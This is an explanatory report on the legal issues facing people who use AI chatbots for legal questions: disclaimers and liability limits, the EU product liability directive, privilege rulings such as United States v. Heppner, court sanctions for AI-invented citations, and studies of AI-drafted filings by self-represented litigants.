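Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) for US users are the most direct: "don't rely on the services for medical, legal, financial, or other professional advice", unless a particular service's terms allow it. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a substitute for professional advice" and to use it at their "sole risk". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on Claude's output "without independently confirming" its accuracy. Anthropic forbids relying on Claude to buy or sell securities but has no equivalent rule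 for legal advice.

All three companies provide their services "as is", which means they do not promise that the answers are right. They also limit how much they will pay. The table shows the limit for the tenant if she uses a free account and if she has paid $20 a month for a year.

| Developer | Basis of the limit | Free account | $20 a month for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 |
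| Anthropic | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 |
| Google | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $200 | $240 |

The $100 limit is a third of one percent of her loss, and she would still have to win a claim against the provider to get it. OpenAI and Google also exclude indirect losses, and either could argue that a lost lawsuit is an indirect loss. Anthropic excludes both direct and indirect losses.

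A court may refuse to enforce some of these terms, and all three companies accept that their liability limits apply only as far as the law allows. Google does not limit its liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A single wrong date is unlikely to count as either, but a developer that knew its chatbot often gave tenants the wrong deadline and did nothing would face a greater risk of liability.

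OpenAI also requires arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account or brings an individual claim in small claims court. It bans class actions too. If the same mistake cost a thousand tenants $500 each, few would find it worthwhile to bring a case alone.

Anthropic requires consumers to cover its losses from claims that arise out of their use of Claude, while OpenAI and Google require this only of businesses and organisations. Suppose the tenant used Claude to file a hopeless case, and the landlord sued Anthropic over it, much as Nippon Life is suing OpenAI. Under the contract's wording, Anthropic could then ask her to pay its legal bill. That is a strange risk for her to take on in exchange for a free answer, although Anthropic would probably gain little by pursuing her for the money, and a court might not allow it.

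These terms do not fit well with what the products do. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that ChatGPT still drafted contracts for people who asked, although OpenAI's rules forbid using it for tailored advice. When news outlets reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had newly restricted legal advice, Karan Singhal, its head of health AI, denied that the terms had changed. *No change in our terms* (Kanchwala, 2025) quotes him as writing that ChatGPT had "never been a substitute for professional advice" but would remain "a great resource" for understanding legal information. That is a reasonable description of how many people should use it, but a tenant who asks for her own deadline and gets a confident date has received advice about her own case.

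### Why losing only money is a problem

Even without these terms, the tenant would have trouble suing for negligence, because losing a lawsuit is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or property damage. She would have a more familiar kind of claim if a chatbot had told her to mix two cleaning products and the fumes had injured her. Courts in the US and England generally make a careless person pay for pure economic loss only in limited circumstances, such as when that person took responsibility for the advice, as a lawyer does by accepting a client.

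The leading English case is Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963). An advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's careless reference for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords decided that someone who gives advice can owe a duty to a person who relies on it, but the bank still won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". AI developers' warnings are similar disclaimers, but they may be less effective against an English consumer today because courts can now refuse to enforce unfair terms. OpenAI has separate terms for people in the UK and the European Economic Area.

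Judges restrict these claims partly because one careless statement can cost an unlimited number of people money. This worry applies to chatbots more than to almost any human adviser, since a model that has learned an outdated rule may repeat it to thousands of tenants. But the total harm could be very large, which is also a reason to want somebody to pay for it.

The tenant could argue that the developer took responsibility through its conduct, because the chatbot gave her instructions based on her answers to questions about her situation, and the developer knows people use it this way. The developer would point to the warnings and probably has the better argument for now, particularly if the warning also appears beside the answer.

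She would also have to show that the developer was careless. A lawyer who misses one deadline has breached a duty to one client, but a developer can say that even a thoroughly tested model will get some answers wrong. A court might therefore judge how the company built and tested the chatbot rather than the answer she received. If the model did as well as human lawyers on similar questions, as some have in tests, she could lose even though the date was plainly wrong. If she overcame these obstacles, she would presumably still have to prove that she would have won her original case.

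Consumer protection law avoids some of these difficulties, but the tenant is unlikely to recover her $30,000 through it. It mainly punishes misleading claims, and it is hard to show that a developer misled users when it told them not to rely on its legal answers. Even DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", settled for only $193,000, enough to cover six losses like the tenant's. New York's stalled chatbot bill would have given her a more direct way to seek compensation.

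### What the EU's new directive covers

Product liability may look more promising because a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, only that a defective product harmed her. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) modernises the EU's product liability rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A tenant in Berlin could use it, but it does not apply in the US or in England and Wales.

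Much of the directive would help the Berlin tenant. It treats software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product, and AI developers as manufacturers. It also covers products that a business supplies for free. A company cannot use its terms to limit or exclude liability, so a $100 cap would have no effect. A warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe.

But the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work. Pure economic loss does not trigger liability. If a chatbot gives the Berlin tenant the wrong deadline and she loses €30,000, she has no claim under the directive.

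If an AI agent organising her files deleted the only photographs of her damaged flat, the directive would cover the material losses from that destruction of data, which might include the value of a lawsuit she could no longer prove. Oddly, she could therefore have a claim for the lost lawsuit if the AI destroyed her evidence, but not if it told her the wrong date. If losing her home caused a medically recognised psychological illness, that would count as personal injury, though she would have to link the illness to a defect in the chatbot.

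The European Union excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from its definition of a product. This would be a problem for someone suing over a chatbot's wrong legal advice. The chatbot's answer is information, but the software generates it for one person as it runs. Courts will have to decide whether to treat a wrong answer more like an error in a book or a fault in the software.

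The directive does not change other national law, so she could still sue under German contract or negligence rules. European legislators made it easier to sue over injuries, damaged property and lost data, but left the usual harm from bad legal advice to those older rules.

### Insurance and guarantees

A lawyer is normally responsible for a mistake that came from an AI tool, but the lawyer's insurer may not pay for it. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for claims connected with AI, intended for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. If a lawyer with such a policy missed a tenant's deadline because a chatbot got the date wrong, the tenant could win a malpractice case and find that the insurer owed nothing. It is unclear how many lawyers' policies contain a similar exclusion. Insurers have less freedom to restrict cover in England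 and Wales, where policies for authorised firms must meet the Solicitors Regulation Authority's minimum terms.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious about covering AI legal advice. Human lawyers mostly make mistakes one at a time, so premiums from many careful lawyers can pay for claims against a few careless ones. If one model gives 10,000 tenants the wrong deadline and each loses $3,000, the losses total $30 million, and all the claims may arrive together.

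OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not guarantee their legal answers, and no AI legal service seems to promise compensation for every loss that a wrong answer causes. Regulated firms such as Garfield come closest to a guarantee. Their clients can sue them for poor work, but the firms do not promise that a client will win.

A real guarantee would be expensive. Vinod Khosla has imagined a personal AI lawyer for every Indian for under a dollar a month. Losses in India would usually be smaller than the tenant's, but a company that charged Americans $12 a year for the same service and spent all of it on compensation could pay for one $30,000 loss a year for every 2,500 users. That price could be realistic if most people asked simple questions and serious mistakes were very rare, but it would be much too low for a service used mainly by people facing eviction or deportation.

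### Clients of human lawyers often recover little

Defenders of AI can reply that comparing it with an insured lawyer overstates the protection many clients have. Many American lawyers who practise alone are uninsured, and a right to sue for $30,000 is worth little if the lawyer cannot pay.

Small losses are hard to recover even from a lawyer who can pay. If the tenant's new lawyer works for a third of the winnings, a $30,000 award would bring in $10,000. At $300 an hour, that pays for about 33 hours of work. In that time, the lawyer has to prove both the malpractice and the original case against the landlord. For a $5,000 loss, the fee would cover less than six hours. Few lawyers would take that case, especially because they would earn nothing if they lost.

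Mr Perry sued his solicitors in February 2009 for about £17,300 plus interest. He lost at trial, where the judge found that he could not honestly have made the claim. He then won £14,556 in the Court of Appeal, but the UK Supreme Court reversed that decision in February 2019. Cases that go this far are unusual, and insurers probably settle many good claims quietly. But the English approach makes the outcome hard to predict, and Burges Salmon's *Lost opportunity to claim can be of uncertain value* (2014) warns that both sides can commit to expensive litigation without knowing what the award might be.

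The reply is strongest for an American with a small claim and an uninsured lawyer, who may recover no more than a chatbot user would. It is much weaker in England and Wales, where clients of authorised firms can usually count on the firm's insurance. It also leaves out how liability can prevent mistakes. A lawyer who may have to pay $30,000 for a missed deadline has a good reason to keep two calendars. A developer that owes each user at most about $100 has a weaker incentive. It still wants accurate answers to keep its customers, but few customers who are given a wrong deadline will ever learn of the error.

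## Confidentiality, evidence and appearing in court

A chatbot's disclaimers can also help a user's opponent get access to what the user typed. If the developer reserves the right to share conversations and the chatbot says it cannot give legal advice, a judge may decide that the conversation was never a confidential legal one. A federal judge in New York relied on both points in February 2026 when he let prosecutors read what a defendant had written with Anthropic's Claude.

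### What a client can keep private

Attorney-client privilege protects what the tenant tells her lawyer about the car repair. *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) lists three conditions: the communication must be between a client and a lawyer, they must have meant to keep it confidential and done so, and its purpose must be legal advice. Privilege covers only the conversation, so the landlord can still ask her in court what she did with the rent.

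Work-product protection covers her preparation for the lawsuit. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege in one way, because a judge can order her to hand over facts that the landlord badly needs and cannot get elsewhere. But it is harder to lose. If she shows a friend her lawyer's letter, she will probably lose the privilege in it, but work-product protection usually survives unless she shows the material to the landlord or makes it likely that the landlord will get it.

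### The 31 documents in Heppner

Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defence. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude.

His lawyers claimed privilege. They said he had typed in information they had given him, made the documents to talk to them, and later shared the contents with them. They admitted they had not told him to use Claude.

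Judge Jed Rakoff first held that Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. Some commentators had argued that using Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to somebody. Rakoff replied that typing something into a word processor does not make it privileged either. This part of the ruling seems to be a sound reading of existing law.

He also held that the conversations were not confidential, because the privacy policy Heppner had accepted let Anthropic use them to train Claude and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. This reasoning is more doubtful, since email companies also store people's messages and may have to hand them over. It also depends on the contract, so the result might differ for a business account whose provider promised not to train on conversations or disclose them.

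On the third condition, Rakoff doubted that Heppner had been seeking legal advice from Claude, though he called this "a closer call". When prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. But people seek legal advice from chatbots whatever chatbots say about themselves, and Heppner's reports on his defence look very much like an attempt to get some.

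Rakoff added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, Claude might arguably have worked like "a highly trained professional who may act as a lawyer's agent". American courts have long extended privilege to some people who help a lawyer advise a client, such as an accountant who explains the client's finances. So a tenant whose legal aid lawyer asks her to build a timeline with Claude may have protection that she would lack if she did it on her own. Rakoff did not decide the point, and Claude's privacy policy could still be a problem.

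Heppner later shared the documents with his lawyers, but unprivileged material does not become privileged when a client sends it to a lawyer. Rakoff also held that Heppner had given up any privilege in what his lawyers had told him by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. Many people could make this mistake. Graciela Dela Torre, whose court filings led Nippon Life to sue OpenAI, allegedly uploaded her own lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT.

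Rakoff also refused work-product protection. Heppner's lawyers had neither written the documents nor asked for them, and they conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it. In Rakoff's view, the protection exists to give lawyers room to think. He disagreed with an earlier decision in his own district that had protected a party's material without requiring a lawyer to direct the work. The law firm McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) treats the privilege ruling as unremarkable but calls the work-product ruling surprising.

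### Warner and the self-represented litigant

On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected Sohyon Warner's ChatGPT material. Warner was suing the fuel equipment company Gilbarco in an employment case and had been representing herself since her lawyers withdrew. Gilbarco and its parent company had demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit.

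Patti (2026) refused the companies' request in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*. The federal rule for civil cases protects what a "party or its representative" prepares for litigation, so it covers a party with no lawyer. He found that Warner had not lost that protection by using ChatGPT, because she had not disclosed anything to an opponent or made such disclosure likely. Generative AI programs, he wrote, "are tools, not persons". The companies had cited no case supporting their position, only a news article containing rhetorical questions.

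The order carries a little less weight than later commentary suggests, because Patti rejected the companies' demand mainly for being late. They had made it 18 days after the deadline for collecting evidence. His reasoning about AI was an alternative ground.

The two rulings are fairly easy to reconcile. Warner was doing a lawyer's job for herself, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. Patti applied a civil rule that mentions parties, while Rakoff, in a criminal case, relied on decisions about protecting lawyers' thinking. Rakoff's point about the privacy policy concerned privilege, which people can lose by sharing the information with almost any outsider. Patti was dealing with work product, which usually survives such disclosure.

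The judges disagree about how to treat a chatbot. Rakoff treated typing into Claude as sharing information with a third party, while Patti treated ChatGPT as a tool. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, agree with Rakoff on privilege. But Heppner would have lost his privilege claim under Patti's view too, because a tool is not a lawyer.

Under these rulings, the tenant's conversations with a chatbot about her defences are probably protected if she answers the eviction claim alone. If she hires a lawyer and keeps asking the chatbot questions, a judge who follows Rakoff might let the landlord read those conversations.

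### Later rulings on AI conversations

Most later decisions have favoured the person who used the AI. The table covers cases described by Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, and in a tracker from the law firm Crowell (2026).

| Case in 2026 | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan v. V2X, federal court, Colorado, March | Self-represented employee | Protected his work, but he had to name the tool |
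| Tate v. Legacy, Texas Business Court, June | Party with lawyers | Protected most of the conversations |
| Assini v. Hayward, New York trial court, June | Self-represented defendant | Blocked a demand to OpenAI for his whole account |
| Fontainebleau v. Boteach, federal court, Florida, October | Defendant | No automatic protection; he must justify each document |

Tate matters most for people who have lawyers. Judge Grant Dorfman read the ChatGPT conversations privately and decided that a party's own preparation can be protected even if the party is not a lawyer. Texas's rule, like the federal civil rule, covers material prepared "by or for a party". Dorfman still ordered the party to hand over pages that were not work product and to identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT.

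In Assini, the opponents demanded every prompt, upload and answer behind the defendant's court papers. They went to OpenAI, which had a copy, without asking the defendant for his conversations. Justice Rhonda Fischer blocked the demand. She accepted the defendant's comparison of his ChatGPT use to making notes on a legal pad.

Lee and colleagues call Heppner an outlier and write that all four civil decisions they discuss distinguish it. But Judge Patti could not have distinguished Heppner in Warner, because he decided Warner before Judge Rakoff published his reasons in Heppner. Heppner still looks like an outlier, because judges in four civil cases had protected AI-assisted preparation.

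Fontainebleau made the protection harder to use. The defendant wanted to withhold all his conversations with AI, but the court required evidence that he had prepared each document for the litigation. Sorting conversations is a routine expense for a company with a legal department, but it would be much harder for a tenant with 200 chats about rent, heating and her divorce.

These are all trial-court rulings, so they do not bind other courts. English law also protects material that people prepare for litigation, even without a lawyer, but only if it is confidential. An English judge who agreed with Rakoff about privacy policies could therefore refuse protection that American civil courts have given.

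### Putting the other side's documents into an AI

Each side in a lawsuit often has to hand over documents to the other that it would rather keep private. A court may issue a protective order, which limits what the recipient can do with them. Using AI to read these documents raises a different problem from keeping one's own preparation private, because the secrets belong to someone else.

Archie Morgan, who was representing himself in a discrimination suit against the defence contractor V2X, appeared to have put some of the company's confidential information into an AI tool, and V2X wanted to know which one. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) protected Morgan's AI-assisted preparation. She reasoned that people without lawyers have to meet the same standards as people with lawyers, so they should have the same protection. She also rejected the idea that people lose all privacy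 when they use a company's servers, since nearly everyone's email depends on such servers.

But she ordered Morgan to name the tool, because he had not shown how naming it would reveal his strategy. She also changed the protective order. Neither side may now put confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract bars it from storing or using that information for training. The contract must also bar the provider from sharing the information, except where the service requires it, and must let the user have it deleted. A party who relies on such a contract must keep written proof of its terms.

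The judge acknowledged that this rules out most, if not all, cheap and free AI tools, and that it "disadvantages pro se litigants" (people without lawyers). V2X's lawyers can buy a business product with the right contract. Morgan can still ask a chatbot about discrimination law, but he would have to read V2X's confidential records himself. The judge's reasons are good, but the side with less money now has to do more of the work by hand.

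In Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals, another court went further and barred the use of "open-loop" AI tools (as opposed to secure, closed ones) with any material the parties exchanged in the case, according to Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*.

These orders are also becoming easier to break by accident. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb, gave OpenAI's Codex program access to confidential files on his computer. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files had stayed on his drive. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that on 2 December a magistrate judge ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to an AI tool. Tillman had conceded that the program reviewed an expert report, and he had not first certified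 in writing the safeguards that the order required. The decision seems right, since an AI agent has to read a file to work on it. But somebody who lets an agent tidy a folder may not think of this as sending documents anywhere.

### Should conversations with AI be privileged?

In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a new "AI privilege" after a court ordered OpenAI to preserve users' conversations in the copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times and others. He thinks talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor, because people confide in ChatGPT as they would in a professional.

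The usual argument for attorney-client privilege supports him to some extent. A tenant who fears that her landlord will read her questions may leave out the car repair, and then get advice that ignores the weakest part of her case. Dominguez Braswell noted that chatbots simulate empathy and invite people to reveal sensitive information, often without understanding what happens to it afterwards. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report on the growing number of Americans whose conversations with chatbots have become public in court.

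Ira Robbins, a law professor whom Rakoff quotes, argues that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship". A lawyer's client trusts a licensed professional who owes them duties and can face discipline, and no chatbot fits that description. Altman's comparison is weak here, because OpenAI itself tells users not to rely on ChatGPT in place of a professional.

Privilege also hides evidence that might show what really happened, so courts interpret it narrowly. An AI privilege could hide far more, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for almost everything. If it covered only legal conversations, judges would have to separate them from the rest, perhaps by reading them.

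OpenAI would benefit from an AI privilege because users would trust ChatGPT more and fewer people could demand its records. Altman may still be right, but this benefit is a reason to ask what the company would give in return. A legislature could limit the privilege to legal tools whose makers accept duties of confidentiality and care, which would answer part of Robbins's objection.

Altman may overstate the tenant's need for a new privilege, because work-product protection probably covers her once she is preparing for a lawsuit. It may not cover questions she asked an AI before then, though the same questions to a lawyer would have been privileged. If she asks in January whether she can withhold rent over a broken heater, and the landlord sues in March, a judge may find that she was not yet preparing for litigation when she asked.

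### Checking what goes to court

Anyone who files a document in a US federal court must make sure that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* notes that this duty, in Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules, also applies to people without lawyers. In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca (2023), two lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

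Some courts now have rules aimed at AI. Since June 2026, New York has required practitioners to confirm that their court papers contain no fabricated citations and to certify that they have complied. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered and rejected a certification rule for AI. Its decision is defensible, because a lawyer who files an invented case already breaks an older rule.

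Checking whether a case exists is now free and fairly quick. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a lookup tool from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, that matches a citation against more than 18 million others. The tool does not catch a real case that the AI has misread or that a later court has set aside. The tenant might also still need a lawyer to notice that she had conceded a point in her brief that she could have won.

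Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He counted 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by that date, and would reach about 200 at the same pace.

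Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline, and says he doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered". He may be right about the trend, though he may yet find more decisions from recent months. The total is harder to interpret because the database, as he says, does not track every false citation, and nobody knows how many the judge and the other side have missed.

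People without lawyers account for most of the cases. Of the 1,492 American entries that the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted on 12 October, 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. People without lawyers are also very common in civil courts, so these figures do not show that they are more careless. Lawyers have less excuse for carelessness because they have more training.

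The British figures are much smaller. By late October, the barrister Matthew Lee had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). Most of this year's British cases involved people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). But a senior Crown prosecutor also cited an invented case to the High Court, and the Guardian understands that it came from an AI answer to an internet search.

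As far as the database records, most of the American lawyers in it did not have to pay anything. Vaquill found monetary amounts in only 158 of the 587 entries, with a median of $3,000, and professional sanctions in 116. The amounts include other people's legal fees as well as fines. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky.

Courts seem to punish dishonesty about a mistake more than the mistake itself. In Couvrette, someone deleted the invented cases but left in the statements of law that relied on them, which the judge called a cover-up. In another case, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more open. A Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern for his false citations was suspended for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days.

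A self-represented person has no licence to lose and may get only a warning, as one did in a 2024 Hawaii case in Charlotin's database. But a judge can impose costs or reject the document. Rejection could matter more to the tenant than a fine if the document is her answer to the eviction claim.

### Who may speak for someone else

US federal law lets people conduct their own cases or have a lawyer do it. State courts generally do the same, with exceptions for some kinds of case. A company usually needs a lawyer because it cannot appear in person. Some government agencies, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, also allow trained non-lawyers to represent people.

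In England and Wales, speaking for someone in court is a reserved activity, but judges have more freedom to make exceptions. The tenant may bring a "McKenzie friend", who can sit beside her, take notes and quietly give advice, but cannot address the judge without permission. In a small claims hearing, a friend can usually speak for her if she attends too.

These rules leave no obvious place for an AI advocate. A judge must be able to question whoever is speaking and punish them for lying. Current models could probably answer many of the judge's questions, but a court cannot hold software in contempt. English judges' power to let an unlicensed friend speak in court was also written for people, and they could not easily extend it to a program.

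In March 2025 a self-represented man had permission to play a video of his argument before a New York appeals court, but the speaker turned out to be an AI-generated man, and the judges stopped the video within seconds. Under DoNotPay's earpiece plan, the defendant himself would have repeated the AI's words, which would technically have avoided the rule on representation, but the plan would still have faced the limits on recording in court.

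The tenant can, however, have an AI write out what she wants to say, practise answering the landlord's likely questions with it, and take the notes to the hearing. Legally, she is then speaking for herself. She will have no help if the judge asks something her notes don't cover, which may happen almost immediately in a short eviction hearing.

### Evidence produced by a machine

Suppose the landlord uses software to analyse photographs of the flat, and the output attributes $4,000 of damage to the tenant. If a surveyor testified to the same conclusion in federal court, the judge would first have to decide under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether the surveyor's methods were reliable. The landlord might avoid that check by submitting the software's report without an expert.

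Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. If machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert but would count as expert testimony coming from a human, it would have to meet the standards for expert testimony. The landlord would have to show that the software's conclusion would help the judge or jury, was based on enough data, and came from reliable methods applied reliably to the photographs. The rule would not cover simple instruments such as thermometers, or legal arguments drafted with AI. It would apply only in federal courts, so it would not govern an ordinary eviction case, but many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones.

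The rule has not taken effect, and its prospects are uncertain. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts the rules, voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In June 2026 the committee above it declined to act and sent the proposal back for more study. The Advisory Committee planned a small conference on it for the fall, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

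Critics disagree about what is wrong with the proposal. The American Bar Association considers it redundant. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, fears it would make courts treat ordinary location data and security footage as suspect. Others find it too narrow because it covers only evidence that a party admits came from a machine. If the landlord submitted a faked photograph and swore it was real, Rule 707 would not help the tenant. The committee is studying deepfakes separately.

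Cost is a more serious objection for people like the tenant. Proving or challenging the reliability of a complex AI system may require a technical expert. The rule would protect her from a landlord who relied on untested software, but she would have to meet the same standard to use an AI analysis of her own photographs, and she might not be able to afford the proof.

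## What happens when people without lawyers use AI

Many people who ask AI about a legal problem never go to court. They want to know what a letter means or whether they can get a deposit back. The people Vinod Khosla promised a lawyer need their disputes to end better than they would have without AI, but the available figures mostly show how many people use it and what they write with it.

### Who asks AI for legal help

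Davies reports that in a 2026 Clio survey, nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. Clio sells software to law firms, so it has a reason to tell lawyers that their clients are changing. The 46% figure also reflects only what people say they would do, as does the finding in *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) that four in ten adults would consider using AI that way.

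In a British survey, the legal charity JUSTICE and a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab questioned 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the past two years. Of those with a dispute, 233 (about one in six) had discussed it with a chatbot, according to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026). Seventy-seven people shared their transcripts, which included questions about bailiffs, deposits, a faulty electric car and a neighbour's parking. One person pasted in an email from their own solicitor and wrote, "Can you explain this in normal person language".

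Only 6% of the chatbot users, or about 14 people, relied on AI alone. Many also tried search engines, government websites, advice centres or relatives. The chatbot users were less likely than other people with disputes to have had help from a solicitor or barrister, but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a helpline. Someone may therefore catch a chatbot's mistake before it does harm, although advice centres reportedly struggle with the amount of AI-written material people bring them. Using several sources also makes AI's effect difficult to measure. If a tenant keeps her home after consulting ChatGPT, Citizens Advice and her sister, it is hard to tell which of them helped.

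Chatbot users were more likely to be young, male and in work. JUSTICE worries that AI will help some people while leaving the most excluded further behind. That seems likely if advice centres lose funding because funders assume everyone has a chatbot.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls and the head judge of civil justice in England and Wales, said in February 2026 that "almost every individual litigant in person and small business" was using AI (Vos, 2026, *Justice for all, justice for the accused*). He gave no data, and JUSTICE's figure of one in six is far lower, although people who go to court without a lawyer may well use AI more than people with disputes in general. Vos also predicted "many more civil claims because AI can create them free of charge".

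AI can also dissuade people from pursuing a dispute. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, describes research by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales. The research found that AI was more likely to influence unhappy clients not to complain than to complain. This saves everyone time if the complaints were weak, but a client who drops a good complaint on a chatbot's advice may lose money without anybody noticing.

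### AI writing in American court filings

The best evidence on court cases comes from two studies of the US federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share of non-prisoner civil cases with a self-represented party rose from about 11% in the years before ChatGPT to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise in the share of plaintiffs without lawyers, from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it.

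The growth came almost entirely from people bringing cases. Shah and Levy counted about 19,700 cases a year in which only the plaintiff was self-represented between 2015 and 2022, and 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The tenant facing eviction is a defendant, so we can infer little about people like her from the increase. Her case would also normally be in a state court, where over 90% of American civil litigation takes place.

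Shah and Levy took 200 of the complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

The 18% is easy to misread because the study's 1,600 complaints came from plaintiffs both with and without lawyers, and lawyers probably wrote most of them. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, which criticises the study, wrongly describes all 1,600 as coming from people without lawyers. The 18% is also just 36 complaints out of 200, so the true share could plausibly be from about 13% to 24%.

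Pangram seems to raise few false alarms. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available. Georgetown Law objects that AI detectors tend to flag the writing of non-native English speakers and to miss paraphrased AI text. The first objection has some merit, because the check used mostly lawyers' writing and so doesn't show how Pangram treats a complaint that an immigrant wrote without a lawyer. If Pangram misses paraphrased text, the real share is higher than 18%.

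Cohen-Sasson studied 12,842 complaints about civil rights and certain other federal laws, all from people without lawyers. The study scored each complaint on three features common in AI writing (sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary) instead of using a commercial detector. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted that earlier level. That left 13.9% of the complaints that people had drafted freely since ChatGPT's release, and 4.3% of those on standard court forms. These are averages over almost three years in which AI use grew quickly, so the latest shares are probably higher.

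Neither study proves that AI caused the rise in cases, but Shah and Levy offer fairly good circumstantial evidence. The rise is concentrated in types of lawsuit that people already often brought without a lawyer, such as civil rights claims, and is almost absent from areas like patents. In all but six states, the 2025 total was also higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

AI probably explains a good deal of the increase. Georgetown Law thinks economic hardship explains the figures at least as well, because people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. But that would produce more self-represented defendants, and their number fell. Georgetown Law offers a better alternative when it points out that federal agencies cut back their enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which may have left people to sue for themselves. That could account for part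 of the latest jump, but the share had already reached 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before those cuts.

In England and Wales, quarterly county court claims rose by 30%, from 319,242 at the end of 2022 to 415,807 at the end of 2025. JUSTICE warns that the link to AI use is only a correlation. Claims were low at the start of this period, and the courts were still recovering from Covid-19.

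### Better documents, uncertain results

Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice of England and Wales, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers "more helpful, easier to digest". She also said that they are shorter, according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). American judges, by contrast, have complained about the number, length and complexity of AI-written filings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot will shorten a rambling letter or produce a 40-page motion, depending on what the user asks for.

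A clearer document does not always lead to a better result, and Cohen-Sasson's comparison suggests how large the gap between clarity and results can be. The comparison covers complaints that people wrote without a court form after ChatGPT's release. The last three rows include only cases that had ended.

| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
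| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% (3 of 47) | 8.4% (28 of 333) |

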